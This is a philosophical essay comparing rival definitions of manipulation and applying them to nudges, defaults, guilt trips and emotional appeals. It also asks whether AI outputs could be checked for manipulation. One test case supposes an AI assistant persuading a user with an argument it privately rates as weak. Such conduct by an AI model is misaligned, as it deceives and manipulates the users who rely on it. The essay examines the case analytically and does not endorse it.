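# How rival definitions of manipulation judge nudges, defaults and emotional appeals

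## What a definition of manipulation has to decide

Manipulation is a way of influencing what people believe, feel or do. Philosophers usually place it somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion means offering reasons that another person can think over and judge. Someone who coerces another person narrows that person's options until only one makes sense. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) describe persuasion and coercion in roughly these terms in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, and add that both are open, in that a person who faces an argument or a threat usually knows it. The influencer is the person, organisation or AI system that exerts the influence, and the target is the person being influenced.

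Many kinds of influence are neither persuasion nor coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) begins with Irving, who has failed to argue Tonya out of a plan and is unwilling to use force. He can still exaggerate the plan's drawbacks, make her feel guilty, undermine her confidence in her own judgment, or nag until she gives in. Most people would call each of these manipulation, although nagging looks more like pressure than trickery. But plenty of influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion is innocent. Shlomo Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025) gives the examples of a customer smiling at a clerk and a candidate wearing smart clothes to an interview. Both aim to influence someone without offering a reason, yet normally nobody thinks of either as manipulative. A definition therefore has to say what else makes an influence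 manipulative, besides being neither persuasion nor coercion.

Pairs of similar cases show the difficulty best. The philosopher Anne Barnhill collects several in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*. A homeowner bakes cookies before an open house because buyers are more willing to make an offer on a house that smells of baking. A baker sets cookies in an open window because the smell draws in passers-by. Barnhill counts only the homeowner as a manipulator, though both use the same smell to make a sale. In another pair, a father makes his daughter feel guilty. Barnhill calls it manipulation when he goes on about how ill with fear her holiday in Brazil will make her parents, but not when he tells her that she was wrong to embezzle from her employer.

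A definition has to say what separates the two cases in each pair. With the smells, the difference might be that a passer-by learns something about the bakery, while a buyer learns nothing about the house. With guilt, it might be that the feeling is appropriate for embezzlement but not for taking a holiday. Philosophers disagree about how to turn such explanations into a general rule.

### Which influences manipulate, and when that is wrong

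The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two questions. The identification question is which influences are manipulative, and the evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong. Someone can therefore call an influence manipulative and still approve of it. Susser and colleagues find it plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria to put healthier food at eye level, but add that the benefit may justify it. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) likewise allows that police officers may be justified in manipulating kidnappers to stop a kidnapping.

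Treating these questions as one causes problems. If manipulation were defined as every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and were always wrong, argument would be the only permissible way to influence anyone without coercion. Few people could live by that. Most philosophers also avoid making wrongness part of the definition, the way it is part of the definition of "murder". Allen Wood, quoted in the encyclopedia, gives the reason that moral argument ought to start from facts about a situation that give us grounds to condemn or approve. Calling an act manipulative would not supply such a fact if the word already meant that the act was wrong.

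Few philosophers hold that manipulation is always wrong, since an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is seems to act rightly. A common weaker view is that manipulation always counts against an act, but other considerations can outweigh it. A still weaker view is that there is only a presumption against manipulation, which can lapse altogether, as it does for a feint in a football match. According to the encyclopedia, Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because so much of ordinary social life depends on it. Sunstein's *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two grounds for why manipulation is wrong when it is wrong. The Kantian ground is that it takes away people's agency and insults their dignity, and the welfarist ground is that it displaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake.

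All of this leaves the identification question open. It also means that judging a pension scheme manipulative is not enough to show that the employer should scrap it.

### Nudges and defaults

Much of the recent argument concerns nudges. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler introduced the word for a deliberate change in how a choice is presented that steers people without removing options or changing costs much. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not, because it removes an option. Deliberately setting a default, the option a person gets if they do nothing, is among the most common nudges. Thaler and Sunstein's recommendations include defaults that lead people to save for retirement.

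Nudges are hard cases for a definition of manipulation because they are designed not to force anyone, yet many give the target no reasons. They also work in different ways. A nutrition label gives a shopper information to weigh, whereas placing a product at eye level can influence a shopper who never thinks about the placement. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines a patient's consent, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they agree far less about how to tell whether an influence is manipulative, and this disagreement is clearest over nudges.

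### A condition that a machine could check

People who build and regulate AI systems have a practical reason to want a precise answer to the identification question. Conversational AI systems now advise a very large number of people, and in experiments they have changed what participants believe and do. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) found such changes across public policy, finance and health in a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 participants, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The European Union's AI Act already forbids some manipulative practices when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A developer with a checkable condition for non-manipulation could train a model to meet it, screen replies before users see them, and show a regulator the results. But finding such a condition raises the same problem that philosophers face. In the *International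 AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, and that the difficulty of defining manipulation complicates efforts to monitor AI outputs for it.

Three terms from logic and engineering make the wish more exact. A predicate is a condition that is either true or false of each case. "This invoice is for more than 100 euros" expresses a predicate, and "this influence is manipulative" would too if it were definitely true or false in every case. A specification states the properties a system must have. A checker is a procedure, human or automated, that uses what it can observe to decide whether a predicate holds.

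Safety engineers treat these as separate jobs. In *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), developers first specify exactly which properties they want and validate the list by asking whether those properties are worth having. They then design and build a system to match, and finally verify that it does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that verification should give high confidence even in novel contexts. Even then, verification doesn't show that the developers specified the right properties.

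Some specifications are feasible to write. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) gives as examples rules for lawful driving by an autonomous car and a limit on how dangerous the molecules identified by an automated laboratory may be. It also warns that specifications get harder to write in more open-ended settings, where neither the scope of the task nor the meaning of the terms is well defined. The framework grades specifications by level. At level 2, a black-box AI system interprets a specification written in ordinary language. At level 3, people write the specification by hand in a formal language, for limited properties that are suited to it. "Do not manipulate the user", with a second model as judge, would be at level 2.

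To do better, a developer would need a definition with a settled meaning, and a checker would need access to the facts it depends on. The first requirement could be met without the second, because a clear definition could still depend on something no transcript contains, such as what the influencer believed.

### Four definitions

Four definitions cover most of the ground on which the verdicts differ:

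- On the trickery account, manipulation is trying to put the target into a mental state that the influencer regards as faulty.
- On the norm-deviation account, manipulation is moving the target's belief, desire, emotion or attention away from the standard that governs it, whatever the influencer thinks.
- On the covert-influence account, manipulation is intentional influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of.
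- On the bypassing-reason account, manipulation is influence that does not sufficiently engage the target's capacity to deliberate.

A faulty mental state here means a false belief, an emotion that does not fit the situation, attention fixed on what matters less, or a similar failure. The trickery account goes back to a 1996 paper by the philosopher Robert Noggle, and Barnhill restates it with the key words "in the view of the influencer". The covert-influence account comes from Susser and colleagues, and the bypassing-reason account follows Sunstein's wording.

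The literature often classes the norm-deviation account as a kind of trickery account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does so, and treats the question of whose standard counts as a dispute within one family: Noggle's 1996 paper appeals to the influencer's standard, while the philosopher Jason Hanna appeals to an objective one. The two deserve separate names, because the choice of standard changes the verdict. Suppose a father sincerely believes that Brazil is deadly for tourists and frightens his daughter out of a holiday there. On the trickery account, he has not manipulated her, because he thinks her fear is warranted and so isn't trying to put her into a state he regards as faulty. The norm-deviation account measures her fear against the real danger, so on that account he has manipulated her if the danger is slight. Applying the trickery account therefore requires knowing what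 the father believes about Brazil, while applying the norm-deviation account requires knowing how dangerous Brazil is.

All four definitions agree on the easy cases. A liar tries to make the target believe something the liar thinks is false. The belief is false, the target does not see what the liar is doing, and the target deliberates, if at all, from a premise the liar has corrupted. Someone who openly offers a true and relevant reason, and thinks it is a good one, does none of these things. The definitions disagree only on separating cases, which one definition counts as manipulation and another does not.

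### Four test cases

The following cases leave out the plain lie and keep the features over which the definitions differ.

1. The pension. An employer enrols its staff in a pension at 6% of pay unless they opt out, and says so in a letter that few of them read.
2. The lung picture. A health agency shows a smoker a true, graphic picture of a diseased lung.
3. The bedroom clock. A person asks their partner to set the bedroom clock ahead, by an amount that the partner keeps from them.
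4. The exercise argument. An AI assistant persuades a user to exercise, which the user wants to do, with a true argument that the assistant thinks weak but expects to work.

In the pension case, the employer has disclosed the enrolment by letter, but most of the staff still do not know about it, so much depends on whether an unread letter makes an influence open. Nobody has offered the staff an argument for saving 6% rather than some other share, though they are free to leave the scheme.

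When the agency shows the smoker the lung picture, it says nothing false and hides nothing. The picture works largely through fear or disgust, and it may add little to what the smoker already knew about cigarettes. Sunstein opens his article with examples that include frightening warnings a government requires on cigarette packets.

The bedroom clock resembles an example from Cohen, in which a person sets their own alarm clock ten minutes fast to create a false sense of urgency. That scheme is weak because a person who remembers the ten minutes can subtract them. Involving the partner solves this problem. The target has asked for the influence and knows that the clock is wrong, but doesn't know by how much, and so can't work out the right time from it.

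In the exercise case, the argument is true and the goal is the user's own, but it might seem wrong for the assistant to use an argument it thinks is weak. The word "thinks" needs explaining when the influencer is an AI system, since philosophers disagree over whether a system without human intentions can manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several positions, which are to drop the requirement of intent, to keep it and conclude that such systems never manipulate, or to say that they manipulate in a looser sense. The philosopher Michael Klenk looks instead for a lack of concern with whether the method of influence reveals any reasons to the target. The exercise case assumes only that the assistant internally rates the argument as weak, predicts that it will move this user, and uses it for that purpose.

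## Definitions that look for a fault in the target's state of mind

The trickery and norm-deviation accounts disagree about whose standard counts, but both need norms for what a person ought to believe, desire, feel and pay attention to.

### Norms for belief, desire and emotion

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) looks for what eight very different cases of manipulation have in common. In one, a swindler poses as a police officer and persuades a woman to withdraw her life savings. In others, an adult sulks until a friend gives in, and Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread. In another, students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner supposedly got him to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped towards the door. Only some of these cases involve deception, so deception can't be the common feature. Noggle argues that in each case somebody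 tries to lead another person astray. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings, and says a manipulator tries to move one of them away from its ideal setting.

The two ideals for beliefs are that a belief should be true and that a person should attend to it if and only if it is relevant to the situation. A lie violates the first ideal. A charity that keeps quiet about how much of each donation goes on salaries violates the second, because it leaves out something donors need to consider. Overwhelming people with true but irrelevant facts also violates the second.

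A person's desires should match what they believe there is most reason to do. Skinner did not believe the hallway was a better place to lecture from, but the conditioning made him want to go there. Temptation creates the same mismatch. A person tempted to break a fast still believes that fasting is right, but wants the bread more.

Emotions should fit the facts, and they should make important things stand out. When Mary has to cancel a picnic, sadness is appropriate, so Paul manipulates Peter by trying to make him angry with her instead. In Noggle's subtler example, a couple, Jack and Jill, are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be planning layoffs, hoping she will be too anxious to argue. Jill learns nothing false, and her anxiety may well fit the state of her job, but it has no bearing on which family to visit.

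Noggle's test is the direction in which an influence moves someone's beliefs, desires or emotions, so the same technique can be manipulative in one case and innocent in another. By this test, it isn't manipulation to describe starving children in vivid detail so that a listener will give their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves. Nor is it manipulation when a therapist uses conditioning to give a patient desires that match the patient's own beliefs about what they have reason to do.

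The philosopher Claudia Mills proposed a narrower view in 1995. In a passage quoted in Noggle's *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), she writes that a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good", knowing them to be bad. The manipulator cares about whether a reason will move the target, and a bad reason may do that better than a good one. This describes dishonest arguments well. But Noggle points out that some manipulators offer no reasons at all, and Barnhill raises the same objection using the example of the homeowner who bakes cookies before a viewing. Mills's condition is best read as the trickery account restricted to reasons and arguments.

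### Two conditions

Four letters are enough to state the accounts exactly:

- *r* is the state that results from the influence, or that the influencer is trying to produce.
- *o* is the state the target would otherwise have been in.
- *s* is the state that the norm really calls for.
- *b* is the state that the influencer believes the norm calls for.

On the trickery account, an influencer manipulates someone by trying to give them a belief, desire or emotion that the influencer believes is further from the ideal than the one they already have. The comparison is with the person's existing state because, as Noggle notes, few people have ideal beliefs, desires or emotions to begin with.

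Noggle has two reasons for using *b* instead of *s*. The first is a parallel with lying. People lie when they assert what they believe to be false, even if it turns out to be true, and it would be odd if someone could tell a cunning lie without manipulating anyone. The second is that influencers should be able to tell whether their acts are manipulative, because a rule against manipulation is of little use to people who can't know when they are breaking it.

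The norm-deviation account uses the objective standard, *s*, and holds that an influencer manipulates by bringing about *r* when *r* is further from *s* than *o* is. Jason Hanna favours this standard. In a 2015 paper quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes at least some manipulation as the intentional use of "nonrational means of influence" that make the target's deliberation worse. His description is narrower than the account's condition alone, which would also count every honest argument that happened to mislead someone.

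### Measuring a faulty belief

This invented example shows how the norm-deviation account could measure a fault in a belief. Suppose that 4% of the houses in a district have subsidence. A surveyor finds a crack in one of the district's houses. Cracks of this kind are six times as common in houses with subsidence as in houses without it. By Bayes's rule, the crack multiplies the odds of subsidence by six, from 1:24 to 1:4, so a buyer who has read the survey should put the risk at 20%.

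A rival bidder now tells the buyer that the surveyor noticed the crack and that the estate agent has mentioned it too. Both statements are true, but the agent only knows about the crack from the survey. The buyer treats them as two independent findings and multiplies the odds by six twice, which gives odds of 36 to 24, or a 60% risk. The evidence still warrants 20%, so the message has left the buyer's estimate 40 percentage points too high.

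In the notation above, *s* is 20% and *r* is 60%. If the buyer would otherwise have read the survey correctly, *o* is also 20%, and the message moves the buyer away from the standard. But suppose the buyer had panicked on first reading about the crack and would otherwise have put the risk at 90%. The same message then brings the buyer 30 points closer to the standard, so it isn't manipulation under the norm-deviation account, even though 60% is still wrong.

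Even for beliefs, the size of the gap depends on the scale. Someone who puts a risk at 11% when the evidence warrants 1% is only 10 percentage points out, but the odds are wrong by a factor of about 12. In the house example the gap is larger in percentage points (40) but smaller in odds (a factor of 6). People can also disagree about the starting figure of 4%, for instance over whether to count all houses in the district or only the old ones. But once they agree on a starting figure and on how strong the evidence is, the 20% follows by arithmetic.

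Nothing comparable exists for emotion. Of two buyers who correctly put the risk at 20%, one might feel uneasy and the other might lie awake at night, and no formula gives the right amount of worry. It isn't always clear which emotion is right either. Noggle observes that sadness, anger, annoyance and shame all suit a person who wants something to be so and thinks it isn't, but they suit different situations. Reasonable people disagree over whether a slight calls for anger or only annoyance, and Noggle doubts that any objective standard settles it.

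Attention has the same problem. An observer could time how long Jill spends thinking about the layoffs while she and Jack discuss the holidays. To call that too long, the observer also needs to know how relevant the layoffs are to the discussion, and Noggle knows of no procedure for determining relevance. The layoffs would be relevant, for example, if Jill couldn't afford the flight to Jack's family without her job. Whether an emotion or someone's attention deviates from a norm therefore depends on somebody's judgment in a way that the 20% does not.

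### A sincere mistake and a failed lie

Suppose the buyer's uncle tells her about the crack and, like the father who sincerely thinks Brazil is deadly, wants to protect her from a risk he overestimates. He has himself counted the survey twice and sincerely believes the risk is 60%. Under the trickery account he does not manipulate her, because *b* and *r* are both 60%. Under the bare norm-deviation account he does, because her estimate went from 20% to 60%. Under Hanna's wording he probably does not, since he only offered what he took to be evidence, but he would be more likely to count as manipulating her if he had frightened her with photographs of collapsed houses.

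Noggle accepts that a racist who sincerely believes people ought to fear another race does not manipulate anyone by stirring up that fear, just as someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat does not lie. Noggle adds that the sincere racist may be doing something worse than a manipulator who only pretends to be racist. The philosopher Gillian Brock offered Noggle a milder counterexample, an advertiser who believes in the product and sells it by non-rational means. Noggle replies that the advertiser's sincerity makes the influence non-manipulative, though it may still be wrong for other reasons.

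In the opposite case, the rival bidder believes the house is sound and tells the buyer it is sinking, to scare her off, but the house really is sinking. Under the trickery account, this is manipulation because the bidder tried to make the buyer believe something the bidder thought was false. Under the norm-deviation account, the answer depends on whether we take the standard for belief to be truth or evidence. If it is truth, the bidder hasn't manipulated her, because her belief is now closer to the truth. If it is evidence, the bidder has manipulated her into a true belief if she becomes almost certain of it, because a rival bidder's word is too weak a reason for that much confidence.

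Noggle's norm for belief is truth, while the calculation above used evidence. In the earlier example, if the house with the crack does have subsidence, an estimate of 60% is closer to the truth than the 20% that the evidence supports. A defender of an objective standard therefore has to specify whether beliefs should be judged by truth or by evidence.

### Whose standard should count

The most detailed criticism of using *b* is in Werner's *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024). Werner imagines a man called Egon who values only his own desires and is sure that other people's beliefs and feelings are ideal when they serve him. Egon deceives people and plays on their emotions whenever it benefits him. Since he never tries to move anyone away from what he considers ideal for them, the trickery account implies that his selfish acts are never manipulative. Egon is an extreme case,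 but many people have a somewhat self-serving idea of what is good for others. The more self-serving their idea is, the less of their behaviour the account counts as manipulation, and Werner finds this backwards. Noggle had already accepted a mild version of this result in the 1996 paper, which says that children who sulk because they really think they deserve more attention are not manipulating.

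Werner also argues that Noggle's account counts some actions as manipulation when they are not. In Werner's example, a racist school principal believes that a certain student ought to stay uneducated. One day, out of professional habit, he treats her with respect and tells her something useful. By his own standard he has led her astray, so the account seems to imply that he manipulated her by being helpful. This objection is weaker than the one about Egon. Noggle requires an intention to lead the other person astray, and the principal may have no such intention if he is acting out of habit. The same reply doesn't work for Egon, because his intentions are clear and the problem is his warped standard.

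A further objection concerns people who want to avoid manipulating others, the people Noggle's account should help most. They must ask what they themselves consider ideal for the target, which Werner points out could mean two things. A man might ask what he would want to feel in his sister's place while keeping all his own values, but this ignores how she differs from him. Or he might imagine having her values too, but then the standard is no longer his. The account doesn't say how far he should go in imagining her values in place of his own.

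Manipulation is harder for outsiders to judge. To decide whether Smith manipulated Jones by making Jones angry, Noggle says, an observer has to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. Noggle concludes that a norm against manipulation should work mainly through people's own consciences, because blame and punishment would often rest on guesses. Public messages are harder still to judge because they have many authors. Noggle asks whose opinion of the reasons would matter for a campaign advertisement made by dozens of people, and lists the majority, the final decision maker and the person who delivers the message as possibilities.

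Werner says that Noggle proposed using two standards in 2018. The influencer's standard would determine whether a person was guilty of acting manipulatively, and an objective standard would apply to policy questions, such as whether health workers should use nudges. Werner objects that this gives one word two meanings with no systematic link between them.

An objective standard has problems too. If two people have thought hard about how one of them ought to feel, and one helps the other feel that way, it is strange to call this manipulation just because they were both mistaken about it. Judging by the target's own standard would avoid this result, but Noggle rejects that standard because influencers often cannot know what it is. Werner adds that it would miss manipulators who exploit someone irrationally prone to guilt, because that person thinks the guilt is deserved.

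In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk asks whether the influencer must intend the target's state to be faulty, or only intend the target to get into a state that happens to be faulty. The rival bidder who frightens the buyer, for example, wants her to go away and would be just as happy if her fears were justified. If manipulators had to aim at the fault itself, very few people would ever manipulate anyone. The trickery condition stated above therefore requires only that the influencer tries to produce the state and believes it to be faulty.

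### The target's own interest

None of these conditions depends on whether the influence is good or bad for the target. Barnhill thinks this makes the trickery account too broad. In one of Barnhill's invented cases, an adviser tells a president that decisions that look tough will win him re-election, and the president invades a country partly for that reason. The adviser knows the president's self-interest is excessive and strengthens it, so the advice is manipulation under the trickery account, but to Barnhill it looks like ordinary political advice.

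Barnhill argues that manipulation doesn't always lead people to act against their interests, so the definition can't be repaired by requiring that it does. In one example, a stubborn heart patient refuses his medicine until a nurse asks, flirtatiously, whether he is going to make her beg. Taking the medicine is good for him, but the nurse has still manipulated him. Barnhill's clause therefore concerns the way the target falls short of an ideal. An influence is manipulative when it makes the target fall short in a way that typically isn't in the target's interest, or probably isn't on this occasion. The second condition covers an adviser who secretly works for the president's opponent. He stirs up a rivalry that normally helps the president, knowing that this time voters will notice it in a debate and dislike it.

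Barnhill's draft measures the shortfall against the manipulator's ideals. The 2014 definition, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, does not specify whose ideals count, and the encyclopedia reports that Barnhill considers ordinary usage inconsistent on this. The clause can be added to either account. Unlike Noggle's account, the draft counts influence as manipulation only if it succeeds, and it excludes plain lies and intimidation. Barnhill admits that these exclusions may look ad hoc.

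The word "typically" is hard to apply because a single fault fits several descriptions. A warning might leave smokers believing cigarettes are even more dangerous than they are. The clause exempts this warning if the fault is described as overestimating the danger of cigarettes, which probably does smokers good on the whole, but not if it is described as overestimating dangers in general, which does people harm. The clause therefore also needs a rule for choosing the description.

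### Charm, nagging and akratic choice

Some familiar tactics, such as nagging, seem to involve no trick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists charm, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. A parent whose teenager nags for a new phone knows what the teenager is doing and why, and may have no false beliefs about it.

Noggle already had an answer for sulking. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. He wants her to give his preference more weight than it deserves under their agreement, which would be a fault of emotion and attention. He isn't trying to inform or deceive her, since she already knew what he wanted. The same answer works less well for nagging. The parent may give the phone exactly the weight it deserves, conclude that it is a bad idea, and buy it anyway to get some quiet.

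Noggle later treats that purchase as the fault. *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) argues that manipulative pressure only works if the target acts akratically, meaning against their own better judgment, as the parent does. In *Manipulation*, Noggle (2025) develops this into the Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that operates by introducing a mistake into the target's mental states or processes. The mistake is a faulty mental state in trickery and an akratic choice in pressure. According to the book, manipulators exploit weaknesses such as the tendency to choose a lesser good now over a greater one later. For the parent, the lesser good is an evening without nagging.

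The idea goes back to the 1996 paper, where temptation already involved wanting one thing while believing there was more reason to do another. Noggle presents the Mistake Account as an extension of that paper. The account does not obviously settle whose standard determines what counts as a mistake, and Werner reads the 2020 version as neutral on that question. Noggle has since set out the account's four main elements in a paper listed in the Journal of Practical Ethics' *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026). The paper is part of an exchange in which Noggle and Cohen each present a theory and reply to the other's, as the editors, De Marco and Davies, explain in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*.

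The Mistake Account counts some uses of charm as manipulation, but not all. Suppose Irving charms Tonya into wanting to please him. If she goes along with his plan while still thinking it is a bad one, her choice is akratic. If the charm makes her overrate the importance of pleasing him, she has a faulty mental state. But she may like him and be glad to do him a favour, with a fair idea of what she will have to give up. She is then making no mistake, so the account does not count his charm as manipulation.

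Two of Klenk's cases are harder for these definitions to explain. One politician gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment without caring about it. Another makes sexist remarks to enrage the opposition, because the outcry will help at the polls. Klenk considers both manipulative, yet the voters accept good arguments and the opponents' anger is reasonable. A defender of the trickery account can reply that the first politician tricks those voters who come to believe the politician cares about the environment. For the second case, Barnhill distinguishes manipulating a person, which means causing a response that falls short of an ideal, from manipulating a situation so that the ideal response is the one the manipulator wants. Provoking justified anger is a way of manipulating the situation, which Barnhill's definition does not try to cover.

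The claim about akrasia is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it remains to be seen whether the claim will convince, and refers to Cohen's discussion of it in a 2025 book. Two more of Klenk's examples show where it may fail. Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. Taylor hates drinking but joins in at a fraternity house because he needs a cheap room there. Carola may well decide that a bad lunch is better than the risk to Mark, and Taylor may well decide that the room is worth the hangovers. If so, neither acts against their better judgment.

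Noggle's defenders could answer that in these cases the influencer has made refusing worse for the target, which makes the pressure a threat or a hard bargain rather than manipulation. That seems acceptable for Taylor but is harder to accept for Carola, because emotional blackmail is one of the ordinary forms of manipulation that the Mistake Account sets out to explain. The answer also makes whether Mark manipulated Carola depend on what she privately thought best. He did if she believed that he was bluffing and that she ought to refuse, but ate the lunch anyway; he did not if she took him at his word, even though he said the same thing in both cases.

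## Definitions that look at how the influence works

Under the covert-influence and bypassing-reason accounts, whether Mark manipulated Carola depends on how his threat affected her choice, regardless of what she privately thought best. He threatened her openly, so on the covert-influence account he didn't manipulate her, at least if he meant the threat. On the bypassing-reason account, the answer depends on how far she could still think the matter over. Neither account, in its simplest form, needs a norm for how worried a wife should be in such a situation.

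### Covert influence, clause by clause

Susser and colleagues summarize their view as "manipulation is hidden influence". Their full definition says that manipulating people means intentionally and covertly influencing their decision-making, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they make decisions. An influence is covert if the target isn't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision.

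The word "intentionally" excludes accidents. If a shop owner dims the lights to save electricity and customers happen to buy more wine as a result, the owner isn't manipulating them. But it is unclear whether the influencer must intend only the influence or the hiding too. Suppose a second owner dims the lights to sell wine and no customer notices, but the owner would happily explain this to anyone who asked. This owner intends the influence but not the hiding. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, thinks the hiding should be intentional as well. Going unnoticed is not enough to make an influence manipulative. As Klenk points out, a patient doesn't notice what a nurse does during an operation, and that doesn't make the nurse a manipulator.

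Susser and colleagues object to manipulation because its target is unaware of it. They argue that everyone is subject to countless influences, but people can usually notice these and allow for them when deciding. A shopper who knows that "last one in stock" is a sales device can discount it. People who can't see an influence can't correct for it, so they act for reasons they don't recognise. The definition doesn't specify how aware a person has to be, though. The shopper may have read about lighting and wine years ago but not be thinking of it while choosing a bottle.

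If unawareness were the only test, any influence that an inattentive person missed would count as manipulation. The clause about what the target could easily discover prevents this. A customer who doesn't notice a salesman's flattery could usually spot it with a moment's thought, so the flattery isn't covert. But the clause doesn't specify how much effort counts as easy, or for whom. A marketing expert may recognise in seconds a technique that a fourteen-year-old would never spot, so the same advertisement could manipulate the teenager but not the expert.

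Finally, manipulators exploit a vulnerability. *Online Manipulation*, a companion article by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), describes vulnerabilities as cognitive or affective weaknesses. Most people share some of these, such as the tendency to judge a price against the first figure they saw. Others are personal, such as a worry about money. The article discusses a 2017 newspaper report that a leaked Facebook document described how advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt insecure. Facebook called the report misleading. Nutrition labels are not manipulative on this account, partly because they help shoppers make up for a weakness rather than exploit it.

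It is less clear whether exploiting a vulnerability is a separate requirement or just the usual way of keeping an influence hidden. Susser and colleagues count deception as a special case of manipulation, and give the example of someone who gets a partner to clean the house by falsely saying that their mother is coming to visit. Believing a partner about this is hardly a weakness, so if exploiting a vulnerability is a separate requirement, the lie counts as manipulation only if "vulnerability" includes ordinary trust.

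### The influence, the mechanism and the intention

The cleaning example also raises a question about what has to be hidden. The partner knows perfectly well that the news of the visit is the reason for all the cleaning. What the partner doesn't know is that the news is false, and why the other person announced it. "Hidden influence" therefore has at least three possible meanings, each of which gives a different condition:

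- The influence is hidden if the target doesn't know that what the influencer did is affecting the choice.
- The mechanism is hidden if the target doesn't know how it is affecting the choice.
- The intention is hidden if the target doesn't know what the influencer is trying to achieve.

In Barnhill's example of a homeowner who bakes cookies before an open house, the influence, its mechanism and the intention behind it can be hidden separately. All three are hidden from a buyer who never notices the smell. Another buyer knows that sellers bake to make buyers feel at home, and expects it to work a little, but doesn't know that the smell also makes the kitchen seem larger. Only part of the mechanism is hidden from this buyer. A third notices that the smell makes the house feel homely but assumes that the owner was baking for the children, so this buyer sees the influence but not the intention.

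Many online influences resemble the second buyer's case. According to press reports that Susser and colleagues cite, Uber told drivers who tried to log off that they were, for example, "$10 away from making $330". A driver can see the message and guess why the company sends it, but may not realize how strongly an arbitrary target can influence someone who was about to go home.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Alan Ware proposed in 1981 that manipulation requires the target to lack knowledge or understanding of how she is being influenced. But few people understand how anything influences them, even good arguments. The condition therefore needs to specify how little the target must understand for the mechanism to count as hidden, and Ware's wording doesn't do this.

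Alan Strudler's version, also quoted in the encyclopedia, describes changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Strudler offers this as sufficient for manipulation but doesn't claim that it covers every case. Applying it requires knowing what the person would have done if the chain had been explained, and how much of the effect would have to disappear for the influence to count as manipulation. For example, a driver might stay out for another forty minutes after seeing Uber's message, but for only ten if the message also explained how targets work. In *Manipulation in politics and public policy* (2024), Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea treat manipulation as a matter of degree and propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure it.

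Other philosophers think manipulation requires hiding the manipulator's intentions. Bělohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation essentially involves deception about those intentions. The encyclopedia quotes Bělohrad's claim that a manipulator "always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions". It also quotes Gregory Whitfield, who holds that manipulators try to get people to want or do something other than what the manipulators think they already want, using methods that "obscure and render deniable" the manipulators' own intentions. Bělohrad's condition requires the manipulator to project a false intention, but Whitfield's may require only vagueness, so an influencer who gives no hint of any purpose could satisfy Whitfield's.

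Hidden intentions explain why Iago is a manipulator, since Othello takes him for a friend. They don't explain nagging or peer pressure, where the target usually knows exactly what the others want. Whitfield answers that manipulators need only plausible deniability. Friends who press an adolescent to smoke, for instance, could say they were joking. According to the encyclopedia, this may not be enough, because peer pressure might work, and might count as manipulation, even when people can't deny what they are up to. Whitfield's reply also leaves open how plausible the denial must be, and to whom. A stranger might believe the friends were joking when their target knows better.

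### Guilt trips in plain sight

Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. One of the main examples is Barnhill's case of a guilt trip, in which a father, Mike, makes his daughter Janice feel so guilty that she cancels a trip to New York. Klenk adds that Janice may know exactly why Mike is doing it, and that he might even admit it.

Susser and colleagues reply to cases like this by suggesting that people who seem to use guilt or temptation openly are usually trying to use it covertly and failing to hide it. On their account, someone who often attempts this is manipulative, even though they succeed in manipulating only when the target doesn't notice. This is plausible for many guilt trips. A father who sighs over the holiday brochures probably hopes that his daughter will take the sigh for real distress rather than a tactic. But the reply depends on his wanting to hide the tactic,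 so it fails if he is happy for her to see it.

Another of Klenk's cases, borrowed from the philosopher Moti Gorin, involves no attempt at concealment, not even a failed one. Two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, and makes no secret of why. After a hard week she gives in, her work suffers and she loses the promotion.

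A defender could still say that the mechanism is hidden, because the victim can't see how her craving builds up. The same answer might cover Klenk's example of Zaire, an expert in online marketing who has never planned to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is getting them and does her best to ignore them, yet she begins to have doubts. Perhaps she doesn't fully understand how the advertisements affect her feelings.

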